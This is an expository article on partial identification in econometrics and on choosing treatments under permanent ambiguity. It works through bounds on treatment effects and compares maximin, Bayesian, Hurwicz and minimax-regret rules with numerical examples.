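# Partial identification and minimax-regret choice when ambiguity never resolves

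## What does it mean that no amount of data can settle a question?

Partial identification is a branch of econometrics, the part of economics that draws conclusions from data. It studies quantities that data can confine to a range but cannot pin down to one number, however many observations are collected. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has developed the field since about 1990, mostly to inform public decisions, such as which treatment a health service should offer or how strict a climate policy should be. Officials often have to make these decisions while the range is still wide, and sometimes it will stay wide permanently.

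Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when data cannot settle a question. The Bayesian rule puts probabilities on the possibilities and picks the option with the best average result. Maximin picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Manski favours minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest, and which often leads to giving similar patients different treatments. Infra-Bayesianism, a newer theory of learning agents, uses sets of probability distributions to represent what an agent can never learn, and plans for the worst case within them. Comparing these rules requires knowing exactly which uncertainty more data would not remove.

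### Sampling error and identification

A statistician who wants to know the average income of a country can draw households at random and average the incomes they report. The result will differ from the true figure by a chance amount, the sampling error, which tends to shrink towards zero as the sample grows. But suppose some households refuse to answer. A sample twice as large contains about twice as many refusals, and if the people who refuse are richer than those who answer, the average will be too low even in an enormous sample. Refusals are common. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, put the share of missing answers about income in the US Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, at more than 40 per cent.

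In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated identification problems from the problem of limited samples by supposing that the researcher already knows the whole probability distribution from which the observations come. An infinite sample would provide that knowledge, so any remaining doubt is not due to sample size. *Identification problems and decisions under ambiguity* (Manski 2000) built its definition on the same idea, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) still uses it. An identification problem exists when a stated set of assumptions, together with unlimited observations from a stated sampling process, does not reveal the distribution that the researcher wants to know.

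"No amount of data" means no amount of data collected in a given way, under given assumptions. Changing the method of collection or the assumptions may shrink the problem or eliminate it.

For most of the twentieth century, econometricians considered a quantity identified if data and assumptions determined its value, and unidentified otherwise. When a quantity was unidentified, researchers usually added assumptions until they had a single number. Manski objected that many cases lie between these two. Data and assumptions partially identify a quantity when they narrow it to a set, called the identified set, that is smaller than the logically possible range and larger than a single point.

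The size of the set depends on what the researcher is willing to assume. In 2003 Manski warned that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable, and he called this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The law ranks assumptions by credibility but does not measure how credible they are. Manski doubts that anyone can define credibility deeply enough to measure it, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible".

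### A worked example

Suppose an observational study, in which doctors and patients chose the treatments and the researcher only recorded what happened, is so large that sampling error is negligible. Of all the patients, 40 per cent took treatment b, and 70 per cent of them recovered. The other 60 per cent took treatment a, and 50 per cent of them recovered. A health service wants to know β, the share of the whole population who would recover if everybody took b, and α, the share who would recover if everybody took a.

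The patients who took b contribute a known amount to β, namely 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The patients who took a also belong in the calculation, since the question is about everybody, but nobody saw what b would have done for them. Let x be the share of them who would have recovered on b. Then

β = 0.28 + 0.6x.

The study contains no information about x. It could be 0 or 1 or anything between, so β lies somewhere in [0.28, 0.88]. The same steps for treatment a give a known part of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and an unknown share y of the b-takers who would have recovered on a:

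α = 0.30 + 0.4y.

This puts α in [0.30, 0.70]. The effect of b compared with a is β − α, which is smallest when β is lowest and α is highest (0.28 − 0.70 = −0.42) and largest in the opposite case (0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58). So the effect lies in [−0.42, 0.58]. The method goes back to Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). The bounds are sharp, meaning that every value inside them fits the data, and ruling any of them out requires a further assumption.

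The recovery rate was 70 per cent with b and 50 per cent with the other treatment, a difference of 20 points. The true effect could be that large, since 20 points lies inside the interval. But if the healthier patients chose b, it could be the worse treatment by as much as 42 points.

The interval for the effect has width 1 whatever the particular numbers are. The range for β is as wide as the share of patients who did not take b (0.6), and the range for α is as wide as the share who did not take a (0.4). Each patient went without exactly one of the two treatments, so the widths always add up to 1. Before the study, the effect could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. The study halved that range, but repeating the same design any number of times would not narrow it further.

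The interval must also contain zero. If the two treatments had the same effect on each patient, everyone who recovered would have recovered on either, and α and β would both equal 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. The data cannot rule this out, because no patient took both treatments. The same argument works for any recovery rates, so observation without assumptions can never establish which of two treatments is better on average, a result that Manski (1999) set out in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*.

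Assumptions can change that. The table gives the ranges that follow in the example from four different starting points.

| Assumption | β | α | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 to 0.88 | 0.30 to 0.70 | −0.42 to 0.58 |
| No patient does worse on b than on a | 0.58 to 0.88 | 0.30 to 0.58 | 0 to 0.58 |
| On each treatment, the recovery rates of a-takers and b-takers differ by at most 0.1 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
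| On each treatment, a-takers and b-takers recover at the same rate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Researchers commonly assume equal rates, often under the name "missing at random". This assumption sets x to 0.7 and y to 0.5, so the naive comparison gives the effect. Manski considers it rarely credible where patients chose for themselves. A compromise is to let the rates differ by a stated amount. Dominitz and Manski describe doing this with election polls, where the researcher caps how far the people who ignore the pollster may differ from those who reply. In the example, if the two groups may differ by a small amount d, the effect lies within d of 0.2. Concluding that b is better on these grounds therefore requires defending the view that the groups differ by less than 20 points.

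A researcher can also narrow the range by combining groups. Manski imagines three clinicians whose separate records put a treatment's survival rate in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If the three treat similar patients, the true rate must lie in all three intervals, which leaves [0.5, 0.6]. The narrowest interval, [0.4, 0.7], does not affect this result.

How informative the bounds are can depend heavily on the assumptions. *Bounding the per-protocol effect in randomized trials* calculates bounds for a trial of bowel cancer screening in which some people did not follow their assigned plan. Without assumptions, the bounds were too wide to be much use in judging screening. With assumptions they considered fairly reasonable, the investigators concluded that screening everybody would cut the risk of the cancer by at most 0.6 percentage points. A direct comparison of the two randomised groups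 had shown a cut of 0.2 points.

### What would settle the question?

Unresolved questions come in three grades, depending on what a researcher would need to answer them. Some can be answered with more of the same data. If the study had covered only fifty patients, for example, the 70 per cent recovery rate among b-takers would be an imprecise estimate, and more records from the same hospitals would make it more precise.

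Finding the effect of b in the example requires a different kind of data, which a randomised trial would supply. If a coin decides who takes b, the people who get b resemble the people who get a in every respect, apart from chance differences that vanish in a large trial. The equal-rates assumption in the table then follows from the design of the trial. Suppose that a trial is run in the same population, everybody takes the treatment that the coin picks, and nobody drops out. If the recovery rates are 0.5 on a and 0.6 on b, then α is 0.5, β is 0.6, and the effect is 0.1. Both rates lie inside the earlier ranges, as they must. For the income survey, the equivalent data would be tax or other administrative records on the people who refused to answer.

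There remain questions that no data can answer, and the same perfect trial leaves one open. What share of patients benefits from b, in the sense that they would recover on b and would not recover on a? The trial shows how many recover on each treatment. It cannot show whether they are the same people, because each patient takes only one. Patients fall into four types, and the trial's two recovery rates are compatible with very different mixtures of them:

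| Type of patient | Share if few benefit | Share if many benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers on either treatment | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Recovers only on b (benefits) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Recovers only on a (suffers harm) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Recovers on neither | 0.4 | 0 |

In both columns 0.6 of the patients recover on b and 0.5 on a. These rates fix the difference between the share who benefit and the share who suffer harm at 0.1, but they don't determine either share. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025) give the general bounds in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*. With recovery rates p₀ on the old treatment and p₁ on the new one, the share who benefit lies between max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀), which here is [0.1, 0.5]. A larger trial does not narrow this range because, as *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains,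 randomisation gives no information about how a person's two possible outcomes are related.

Assumptions can close this gap too. If b harms nobody, exactly 0.1 of patients benefit. If recovery on a and recovery on b are independent, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 benefit, but Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues regard independence as almost always unrealistic, since a robust patient tends to do well on any treatment. Knowing each patient's age or medical history can tighten the bounds. By the formula, though, the bounds meet only if, within each group of similar patients, one of the two treatments has a perfectly predictable result.

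A planner who cares only about the number of recoveries can ignore the open question and prescribe b. For a planner who gives each harm twice the weight of a benefit, moving everybody from a to b is worth 0.1 if few people benefit and 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3 if many do, so even the best possible trial does not show which treatment this planner should prefer. *What's the Harm?* (2022) makes a related point about treatments with an average effect of zero, which may still harm a sizable group of people.

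Applying results to a population that nobody has studied raises a similar difficulty. If a trial enrolled only patients under 75, who make up 80 per cent of all patients, and their recovery rate on b was 0.6, the rate for all patients could lie anywhere in [0.48, 0.68], because none or all of the older 20 per cent might recover. Manski (2025) makes the general point in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* and extends it to doses, since a trial comparing no drug with a double dose gives no direct evidence about a single dose. Such a trial still yields bounds if benefits and side effects both rise with the dose.

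A new trial with older patients would close that gap. But no trial can enrol the patients a decision will affect before that decision is made. A planner can learn about them only by assuming that they will respond as earlier patients did. Climate policy has the same problem, because nobody can observe how the past century would have gone with a different path of greenhouse gas emissions.

Ambiguity is permanent when no data available to the chooser will ever remove it, so whether it is permanent depends on the chooser as well as the question. A health service that cannot run a trial, because the disease is too rare or an ethics board refuses, is left with the interval [−0.42, 0.58], just as it would be if no trial were conceivable.

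### From a range to a choice

In decision theory, a state is one complete way the unknown facts could be. In the observational example, a state is a pair of values for α and β. Since x and y can vary independently, every pair with α in [0.30, 0.70] and β in [0.28, 0.88] is a state, so the set of states is the identified set. Ambiguity means that the chooser has this set but no probability distribution over it. Many economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Theorists often speak of nature, an imagined player who chooses the true state. Infra-Bayesian writers call this player Murphy.

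The regret of option c in state s is the welfare of the best option in that state minus w(c, s), the welfare that c yields. If α = 0.30 and β = 0.88, giving everybody a has a regret of 0.58 and giving everybody b has a regret of zero. If α = 0.70 and β = 0.28, giving everybody b has a regret of 0.42.

Nearly all theorists agree that a chooser should first discard any dominated option, one that does no better than some other option in any state and worse in at least one. The chooser can then use one of four rules to score the remaining options and compare them.

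| Rule | Score of option c | Choose the option with |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | sum over s of π(s) × w(c, s) | the highest score |
| Maximin | min over s of w(c, s) | the highest score |
| Hurwicz | λ × (max over s of w(c, s)) + (1 − λ) × (min over s of w(c, s)) | the highest score |
| Minimax regret | max over s of [(max over d of w(d, s)) − w(c, s)] | the lowest score |

In the Bayesian rule, π is the chooser's probability distribution over the states, and an integral replaces the sum when there are infinitely many states. In the Hurwicz rule, λ is a fixed number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight on the best case, so the rule is maximin when λ is 0. In the minimax-regret formula, d runs over all the available options, and the term in square brackets is the regret of c in state s.

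### Where the ideas came from

The idea of ambiguity goes back to 1921, when the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be expressed in numerical probabilities, from uncertainty, which cannot. The statistician Abraham Wald later developed a general theory of making decisions from data, which culminated in a 1950 book. He studied the maximin rule but claimed only that it seemed in general "reasonable". Leonard Savage reviewed the book in 1951, objected that looking only at worst cases was too pessimistic, and proposed what became known as minimax regret.

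Also in 1951, Leonid Hurwicz proposed ranking choices by a weighted average of their best and worst cases, in a series of discussion papers. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts their history. In the same year, Milnor's *Games Against Nature* compared the competing criteria by the axioms they satisfy. Savage is better known for his 1954 book, which showed that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms behaves like a Bayesian who assigns probabilities to everything. That result seemed to make Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty largely unnecessary.

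In his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people, he reported, would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they have the same preference when betting on black. No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with both preferences, because it would have to be both below and above one half. Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what troubled people about the unknown urn.

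Econometricians and statisticians had meanwhile derived scattered bounds of their own. Ragnar Frisch bounded the slope of a regression line in 1934 for data with measurement errors. Maurice Fréchet showed in 1951 what separate distributions imply about a joint one, which is the mathematics behind the interval [0.1, 0.5] above. In their 1954 study of Alfred Kinsey's surveys of sexual behaviour, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested allowing for the largest error that missing answers could cause. Cochran later played the idea down because the resulting errors were too large to be useful.

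Manski took the opposite view of large ranges when he began deriving bounds systematically around 1990. His working paper *Treatment under Ambiguity* (1996) combined these bounds with the theory of choice, describing a planner who knows the options but not how much good each would do. The definition of 2000 followed. Repeated draws with replacement from Ellsberg's unknown urn would eventually show its proportions, but Manski's planner can collect data forever and still not know which treatment is better.

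## What do maximin and Bayesian rules choose when the interval never narrows?

A health service that can only repeat the observational study must choose a treatment knowing that α lies in [0.30, 0.70] and β in [0.28, 0.88]. If δ is the share of patients who get b, the recovery rate is (1 − δ)α + δβ, which the service wants to maximize.

The lowest values of α and β can occur together, so a maximin planner computes the worst case as 0.30(1 − δ) + 0.28δ = 0.30 − 0.02δ. This is highest when δ is 0, so the planner gives everybody a. A Bayesian planner with a uniform prior over the states expects a recovery rate of 0.58 on b and 0.50 on a, and gives everybody b. A Hurwicz planner who puts weight λ on the best case and 1 − λ on the worst values a at 0.30 + 0.40λ and b at 0.28 + 0.60λ, and so chooses a only if λ is below 0.1.

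Each of these scores is linear in δ, so all three planners treat everybody alike unless the two treatments tie. Manski notes, however, that a Bayesian planner may split the patients if extra recoveries add less and less to welfare as the recovery rate rises, much as a cautious investor splits a portfolio. Such diminishing returns do not affect a maximin planner's choice, which depends only on how outcomes rank.

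Each lower bound counts only the recoveries the study recorded, so a treatment that few people took has a low bound however well it worked. Suppose 25 per cent of patients took b and all of them recovered, while 40 per cent of the others recovered on a. The lower bounds would be 0.25 for b and 0.30 for a, so a maximin planner would give everybody a. A Bayesian planner with an even prior would expect recovery rates of 0.625 on b and 0.425 on a, and would choose b.

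The maximin planner does respond to the data here. If 80 per cent of the original b-takers had recovered, the lower bound for b would have been 0.32, and the planner would have given everybody b.

### A known treatment and a new one

The main complaint against maximin arises when a planner must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one. Suppose the current treatment is known from long experience to cure half of all patients, and a study shows only that the new treatment's cure rate lies in [0.45, 0.95]. If a share δ of patients gets the new treatment, the worst-case cure rate is 0.5 − 0.05δ, so a maximin planner keeps the current one. The planner forgoes a possible gain of 45 percentage points to avoid a possible loss of 5. The upper end of the interval doesn't affect this choice, which would be the same if the interval were [0.45, 0.51]. An even prior gives the new treatment an expected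 cure rate of 0.70, and a Hurwicz planner adopts it whenever λ is above 0.1.

Keeping the current treatment also prevents anyone from seeing how patients fare on the new one. Manski, in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, considers this a drawback of any decision system that favours the status quo, because a society may never learn the value of its innovations. When more experience with the new treatment could have narrowed the range, choosing the current one keeps it from narrowing.

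A maximin planner would still adopt the new treatment if the study had put its cure rate in [0.55, 0.95]. But this assumes the planner knows the interval's endpoints exactly, which would require an infinite sample.

### Judging a plan before the data arrive

With a finite sample, the standard approach since Wald has been to evaluate plans that fix in advance what to choose after each possible set of data. The planner scores a plan in each state by its average welfare over all the data that state could produce. Manski (2020), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, explains that this differs from reasoning with known bounds because unlimited data eliminate the states that do not fit them, whereas a finite sample may be informative but eliminates no states.

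Ten patients try a new treatment whose cure rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The current treatment cures half. A cautious plan is to switch only if all ten recover. If the new treatment's true cure rate is 0.4, all ten recover with probability 0.4¹⁰, about one in ten thousand, and the plan's average cure rate is 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.49999. Never switching gives 0.5 whatever that rate is, so a maximin planner never switches. A larger trial makes a mistaken switch rarer, but its probability never reaches zero. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, derives the same result for every plan that moves more patients to the new treatment when more trial patients recover.

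By contrast, a Bayesian planner with a uniform prior switches in this trial after at least six recoveries out of ten, because the expected cure rate after n recoveries is (1 + n)/12.

In that trial, more patients would eventually reveal the cure rate. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, extend the result to problems where no sample size would. Their planner sees normally distributed data whose average depends on the state, and states that call for opposite choices can produce the same average. They prove that never adopting the new policy is maximin optimal, whatever the data show, under one condition on the welfare of the status quo. The proof is short:

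1. In any state where the new policy is no better than the status quo, no plan can do better than the status quo does there.
2. The worst case of any plan is therefore no higher than the lowest welfare of the status quo across those states.
3. The worst case of never adopting is the lowest welfare of the status quo across all states.
4. If the lowest values in steps 2 and 3 are equal, no plan has a better worst case than never adopting.

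The condition in step 4 holds automatically when the welfare of the status quo is a known constant, like the cure rate of 0.5, and the new policy might be no better. The proof doesn't use partial identification, so the result also covers the ten-patient trial. Montiel Olea and colleagues apply it to an official deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tried. The official assumes that the policy's effects in two countries differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between their characteristics. Estimates from similar countries are therefore relevant, but a maximin official ignores all of them.

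The planner would adopt the new treatment if its range were [0.55, 0.95] and the lower bound could be observed without error. In that case, the plan "adopt when the lower bound exceeds 0.5" would never yield less than 0.5, so it would have the same worst case as never adopting and do better in many states. When the planner has only an estimate of the bound, there is some chance of adopting a treatment that is worse than the current one. That chance, however small, makes the plan's worst case lower than that of never adopting.

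In the observational example, neither treatment's recovery rate is known before the study. One possible state is that nobody would recover on either treatment, so every plan has a worst-case score of zero. Montiel Olea and colleagues remark that every plan is typically maximin when both options can be arbitrarily bad. The planner who gave everybody treatment a could do so only by first treating the estimated bounds as exact and then applying maximin to the remaining states.

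Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, meet the same difficulty when a decision-maker sees a series of signals about a yes-or-no question without knowing how reliable they are. Under maximin, the decision-maker would treat the signals as pure noise, the worst case, and ignore them, so the paper uses minimax regret instead.

### Savage's ladder, and paying to stay ignorant

Savage objected in a 1951 review, in a passage Manski quotes, that in some cases "no amount of relevant experimentation" would stop a maximin planner from acting as if wholly ignorant. Savage (1972), the revised edition of his 1954 book, illustrates this with a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another costs 1 unit. Using it loses 10 units if it is defective, because the owner gets hurt, and gains 1 if it is sound. Suppose a test passes only 1 per cent of defective ladders. An owner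 who trusts the test averages −(0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10) = −1.09 if the ladder is defective, worse than the −1 from throwing it away untested. So a maximin owner throws the ladder away whatever the test result.

In another example, which Savage takes from Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, a person watches n tosses of a coin and then names a number q between 0 and 1. The fine is (1 − q)² if the next toss is heads and q² if it is tails. If the coin's true chance of heads is p, the average fine is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Naming one half makes this 1/4 for every p. Any plan that sometimes names another number has an average fine above 1/4 if the coin is fair. The maximin choice is therefore one half, even after a thousand heads in a row. Savage thought it absurd to ignore the tosses. In both of his examples enough data would settle the question, so permanent ambiguity does not cause the result.

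A planner can avoid some of this by waiting for the data, updating a set of probability distributions, and then applying maximin to the updated set. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2004 that such a planner may pay to avoid free information. For example, suppose a person can take 0.4 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if a fair coin has landed heads. The bet is worth 0.5, so the person prefers it. A sealed envelope contains a red or a black card, and the person's probabilities for red run from 0.1 to 0.9. Before the person chooses, someone offers to reveal whether the coin and the card match (heads with red, tails with black).

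If the coin and card match, the coin shows heads exactly when the card is red, so the probability of heads runs from 0.1 to 0.9. The worst case for the bet is 0.1, so the person takes the 0.4. If the coin and card do not match, heads goes with black, and the range and the choice are the same. Either answer moves the person from an option worth 0.5 to one worth 0.4, so they would give up as much as 0.1 to avoid hearing it. A Bayesian who maximises expected welfare would never give anything up to avoid free information, because they can always ignore it. A maximin planner who could commit to a plan in advance would ignore the answer, but that brings back the insensitivity to data that Savage complained about.

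### The case for maximin

Maximin nevertheless has a respectable foundation in the theory of preferences. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened independence, one of the axioms behind the Bayesian rule. Independence requires that a preference for f over g survive when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when the third option's outcome does not depend on the state. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between f and g must find tossing a coin to decide between them at least as good as either. They proved that these axioms, together with some standard conditions, hold exactly when the person has a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions, and ranks each option by its lowest expected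 welfare over that set.

Ellsberg's urns show why the maximin rule is attractive. Suppose a person's credal set for the unknown urn gives red a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on either colour from that urn has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the known urn, so the person prefers the known urn for both colours, as most people do. Tossing a coin to decide which colour to back in the unknown urn gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the uncertainty-averse person prefers the toss to either bet alone.

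The theorem does not specify which distributions belong in the credal set. If the set includes every distribution over the identified set, the rule reduces to plain maximin, and the planner rejects the treatment with a cure rate in [0.45, 0.95]. If it includes only distributions that give this treatment an expected cure rate between 0.6 and 0.8, the planner adopts the treatment under the same rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms therefore support caution in general but do not require a planner to consider the worst state that the data leave open.

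A second defence is that the rule limits the possible loss. Savage imagines someone recommending a different act on a tip from a broker. He could reply that he can lose at most a small known amount by his own choice, and that nobody can say the same of the alternative. He made this argument for the regret version of the rule, but it applies equally to a guaranteed minimum level of welfare. He thinks it is persuasive only when the maximum loss is small compared with the possible losses from other serious options. By that standard, maximin does well if the new treatment might cure only 5 per cent of patients when the old one cures half. It does badly in the observational example, where choosing a raises the worst possible result by 0.02 but lowers the best from 0.88 to 0.70.

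Maximin is easiest to defend when an opponent chooses the state of the world. Suppose a patrol can watch one of two harbour entrances each night, and a smuggler who has learned the patrol's habits uses the other. The smuggler wants whatever the patrol least wants, so the worst case is also the likely one, and the patrol should choose its entrance at random so that the smuggler has no habit to exploit. John von Neumann had worked out the theory of such games by 1928, and it uses nearly the same mathematics as the minimax rules. This defence does not apply to the choice between a and b, because no one set the recovery rate of the a-takers on b in order to harm the health service.

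### The part of a prior that data never correct

A Bayesian planner in the observational example starts with a probability distribution over everything unknown. Write φ for the facts that an unlimited study would reveal, namely how many patients take each treatment and how many of them recover. As before, x and y are the shares of a-takers and b-takers who would have recovered on the treatment they did not take. The probability of any set of records depends on φ alone, so Bayes' theorem gives

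posterior(φ, x, y) ∝ P(data | φ) × prior(φ) × prior(x, y | φ).

As records accumulate, the first two factors concentrate on the true φ, but the third stays as the planner first specified it.

Suppose one planner expects x to be 0.7 because they think the a-takers resemble the b-takers. Another expects 0.3 because they think doctors steered patients away from b when it would not suit them. Both expect y to be 0.5, which gives a recovery rate of 0.50 on a. After a million records they agree on every observed rate, but the first expects a recovery rate of 0.70 on b and prescribes b, while the second expects 0.46 and prescribes a. Another million records would not reduce their disagreement. The planner with the even prior will likewise always put the probability that b is the better treatment at about 63 per cent.

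Data can shift beliefs about x if the prior links x to φ. A planner who thinks that x is probably close to the recovery rate of the b-takers will revise their belief about x when they learn that rate. But the size of the revision depends on the assumed link, and the records can't be used to test that link.

In ordinary statistics, people can also hold on to their priors despite a lot of data, but there the cause is extreme confidence. In Savage's example, Peter believes that 55 per cent of voters backed a measure, Paul believes that 45 per cent did, and each gives the other's view a probability of one in ten billion. If Paul is right, a random sample of 1,001 ballots has only about an even chance of raising Peter's probability for Paul's figure to 0.05, but another thousand ballots would almost certainly convince him. In the observational example, the two planners will never converge, however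 open-minded they are about x.

Manski objects to the Bayesian rule because a planner whose choice depends on a prior that no evidence can check is relying on an assumption. He turns to other rules where he thinks no subjective distribution would be credible.

### Does every sensible rule have a hidden prior?

Bayesians have good reasons to accept an uncorrected prior. Planners often know something about x. A doctor may be able to explain why frail patients avoided b, and this bears on x even if it is too vague to support a firm bound. A maximin planner can use the doctor's information only by turning it into an assumption that excludes some states entirely. The prior also makes the disagreement easy to state. If y is expected to be 0.5, doctors can argue about whether the expected value of x exceeds about 0.37, the point above which b is the better choice.

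A Bayesian can argue, more ambitiously, that no planner can avoid having a prior. If there are finitely many states and the planner may mix the available options, any undominated option maximizes expected welfare under some prior. A maximin planner who gives everybody option a acts like a Bayesian who is certain that α is 0.30 and β is 0.28, which few people would believe if asked. The Bayesian concludes that, since every sensible choice matches some prior, it is better to choose a prior openly and defend it.

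This argument rules out no plan in the observational example. Giving everybody b is best under the even prior, and all splits of the patients tie for best if the planner expects α and β to be equal. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that no plan is dominated in their setting. The existence of a matching prior is therefore a weak reason to adopt a plan.

The argument also covers only one choice at a time. In Ellsberg's problem, each of the two usual preferences fits some prior, but no single prior fits both. A Bayesian sees this as the real defect because it can lead a person to turn down a sure bonus. Suppose the probability of red could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A maximin chooser would rather let a coin toss decide which of the two colours to bet on, which is worth 0.5, than bet on either colour with a bonus of 0.05, which is worth 0.45 in the worst case. Yet the toss leads to one of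 the same two bets, without the bonus. A defender of maximin will answer that the toss protects against an unfavourable urn and that this protection is worth giving up the bonus. That answer works only if the person judges the plan before the coin lands, because afterwards they hold a bet on one colour with a worst case of 0.4.

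## Why does minimax regret divide people between treatments?

After the coin toss, a person still ends up with a single bet. A health service with thousands of patients can give b to some and a to the others, and the mixture remains after the treatments are assigned. In the observational example, the maximin and Bayesian planners did not divide the patients, but a planner who minimizes the largest regret does so whenever the better treatment is unknown.

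### Balancing two mistakes

As before, δ is the share of patients who get b. If b is the better treatment, the patients on a lose out, and the regret is (1 − δ)(β − α). If a is better, the patients on b lose out, and the regret is δ(α − β). Let M(b) be the largest amount by which b could be better and M(a) the largest amount by which a could be better. The largest regret is then the greater of two numbers:

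(1 − δ) × M(b) and δ × M(a).

Moving patients to b lowers the first number and raises the second, so the greater of the two is smallest where they are equal. Solving for δ gives the share that Manski derived in 2007:

δ = M(b) / [M(a) + M(b)].

In the observational example, M(b) is 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58 and M(a) is 0.70 − 0.28 = 0.42. They add up to 1, so the planner gives b to 58 per cent of patients. The largest regret is then 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24, compared with 0.42 if everybody gets b and 0.58 if everybody gets a. The table shows the recovery rates in the four extreme states.

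| State | All on a | All on b | 58 per cent on b | Regret of the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.30, β = 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.636 | 0.244 |
| α = 0.70, β = 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.456 | 0.244 |
| α = 0.30, β = 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.288 | 0.012 |
| α = 0.70, β = 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.804 | 0.076 |

The split is only slightly worse by the maximin planner's own standard, since it lowers the worst possible recovery rate from 0.30 to about 0.288. Its larger drawback is that it has some regret in every state except those where the two treatments are equally good, whereas giving everybody the same treatment has no regret if that choice turns out to be right.

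The calculation depends only on the range for the effect of b. Suppose the planner assumes that the recovery rates of a-takers and b-takers differ by at most 0.3 on each treatment. The effect then lies in [−0.1, 0.5], and the share on b rises to 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent. If the cap is below 0.2, everybody gets b. So the share changes gradually as the assumptions become stronger, while a Bayesian or maximin planner switches the whole population at once. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that when the planner has only a finite sample, many rules can tie for minimizing the largest regret.

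With no assumptions, the formula has a simple reading. The upper end of β counts the patients who recovered on b plus everybody who took a. Subtracting the patients who recovered on a leaves

δ = (share of the study who recovered on b) + (share of the study who failed on a),

which here is 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. In effect each patient casts one vote. A recovery on b or a failure on a is a vote for b, the other two results are votes for a, and the planner divides the next patients in proportion to the votes. In the earlier case where 25 per cent of patients took b and all recovered, while 40 per cent of the others recovered on a, b gets 0.25 + 0.45 = 70 per cent. The maximin planner gave everybody a there, and the Bayesian with an even prior gave everybody b. The largest regret after such a study is δ(1 − δ), which can never exceed a quarter.

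### The argument for splitting

Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates the idea with an invented disease called x-pox, which kills everybody who goes untreated. Of two candidate treatments, one works and the other does nothing, but nobody knows which is which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everybody the same treatment, so that everybody lives or everybody dies, or it can give each treatment to half the community and be certain that half survive. The minimax-regret choice is the even split. Manski thinks a reasonable person could argue for either policy.

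Maximin also recommends the even split for x-pox, because the best achievable survival rate is 100 per cent in both states, and the two rules agree when the best achievable result is the same in every state. They can differ when it varies. If both treatments might turn out to be poor, a maximin planner concentrates on that state, while a minimax-regret planner nearly ignores it, since no choice could have done much better there. Manski sees this as one advantage of minimax regret. Another is that a choice with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every state, which the planner can establish without a prior. He claims only that such choices are reasonable, because nobody can show that an option is optimal when none dominates.

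Manski often compares the split with an investor's portfolio, but the comparison is less helpful than it looks. A Bayesian investor diversifies only because of diminishing returns, whereas a minimax-regret planner splits even when every recovery counts equally. The planner does so because they compare the largest possible losses on the two sides and give no weight to how likely each is.

M(a) and M(b) do not depend on how likely each mistake is, so a planner who thinks b is ten times as likely to be better as worse cannot use that opinion in calculating them. A Bayesian will object that the two mistakes are rarely equally likely. Manski reserves the rule for planners who have no credible probability for which treatment is better.

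### Ninety per cent, or ten

If the planner knows the value of one treatment, the formula becomes

share on the new treatment = (upper bound − known value) / (upper bound − lower bound).

If the current treatment cures half of all patients and the new one's cure rate lies in [0.45, 0.95], minimax regret gives the new treatment to 0.45/0.50, or 90 per cent, of patients. Maximin gives it to nobody. If the new treatment's cure rate instead lies in [0.05, 0.55], it could be much worse than the current one and at best slightly better, yet 0.05/0.50, or 10 per cent, of patients still get it.

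Neither split reduces the largest regret by much. In the favourable case, giving everybody the new treatment has a largest regret of 0.05, and holding back a tenth of the patients reduces this only to 0.045. If the new treatment cures 95 per cent, holding them back makes the cure rate 4.5 points lower than it could have been. In the unfavourable case, splitting again lowers the largest regret by 0.005, but it exposes a tenth of the patients to a treatment that may cure only one in twenty. In the observational example, by contrast, splitting brought the largest regret down from 0.42 to 0.24. The case for diversifying is strong when the two possible mistakes are of similar size, but it is weak here because one is nine times the other.

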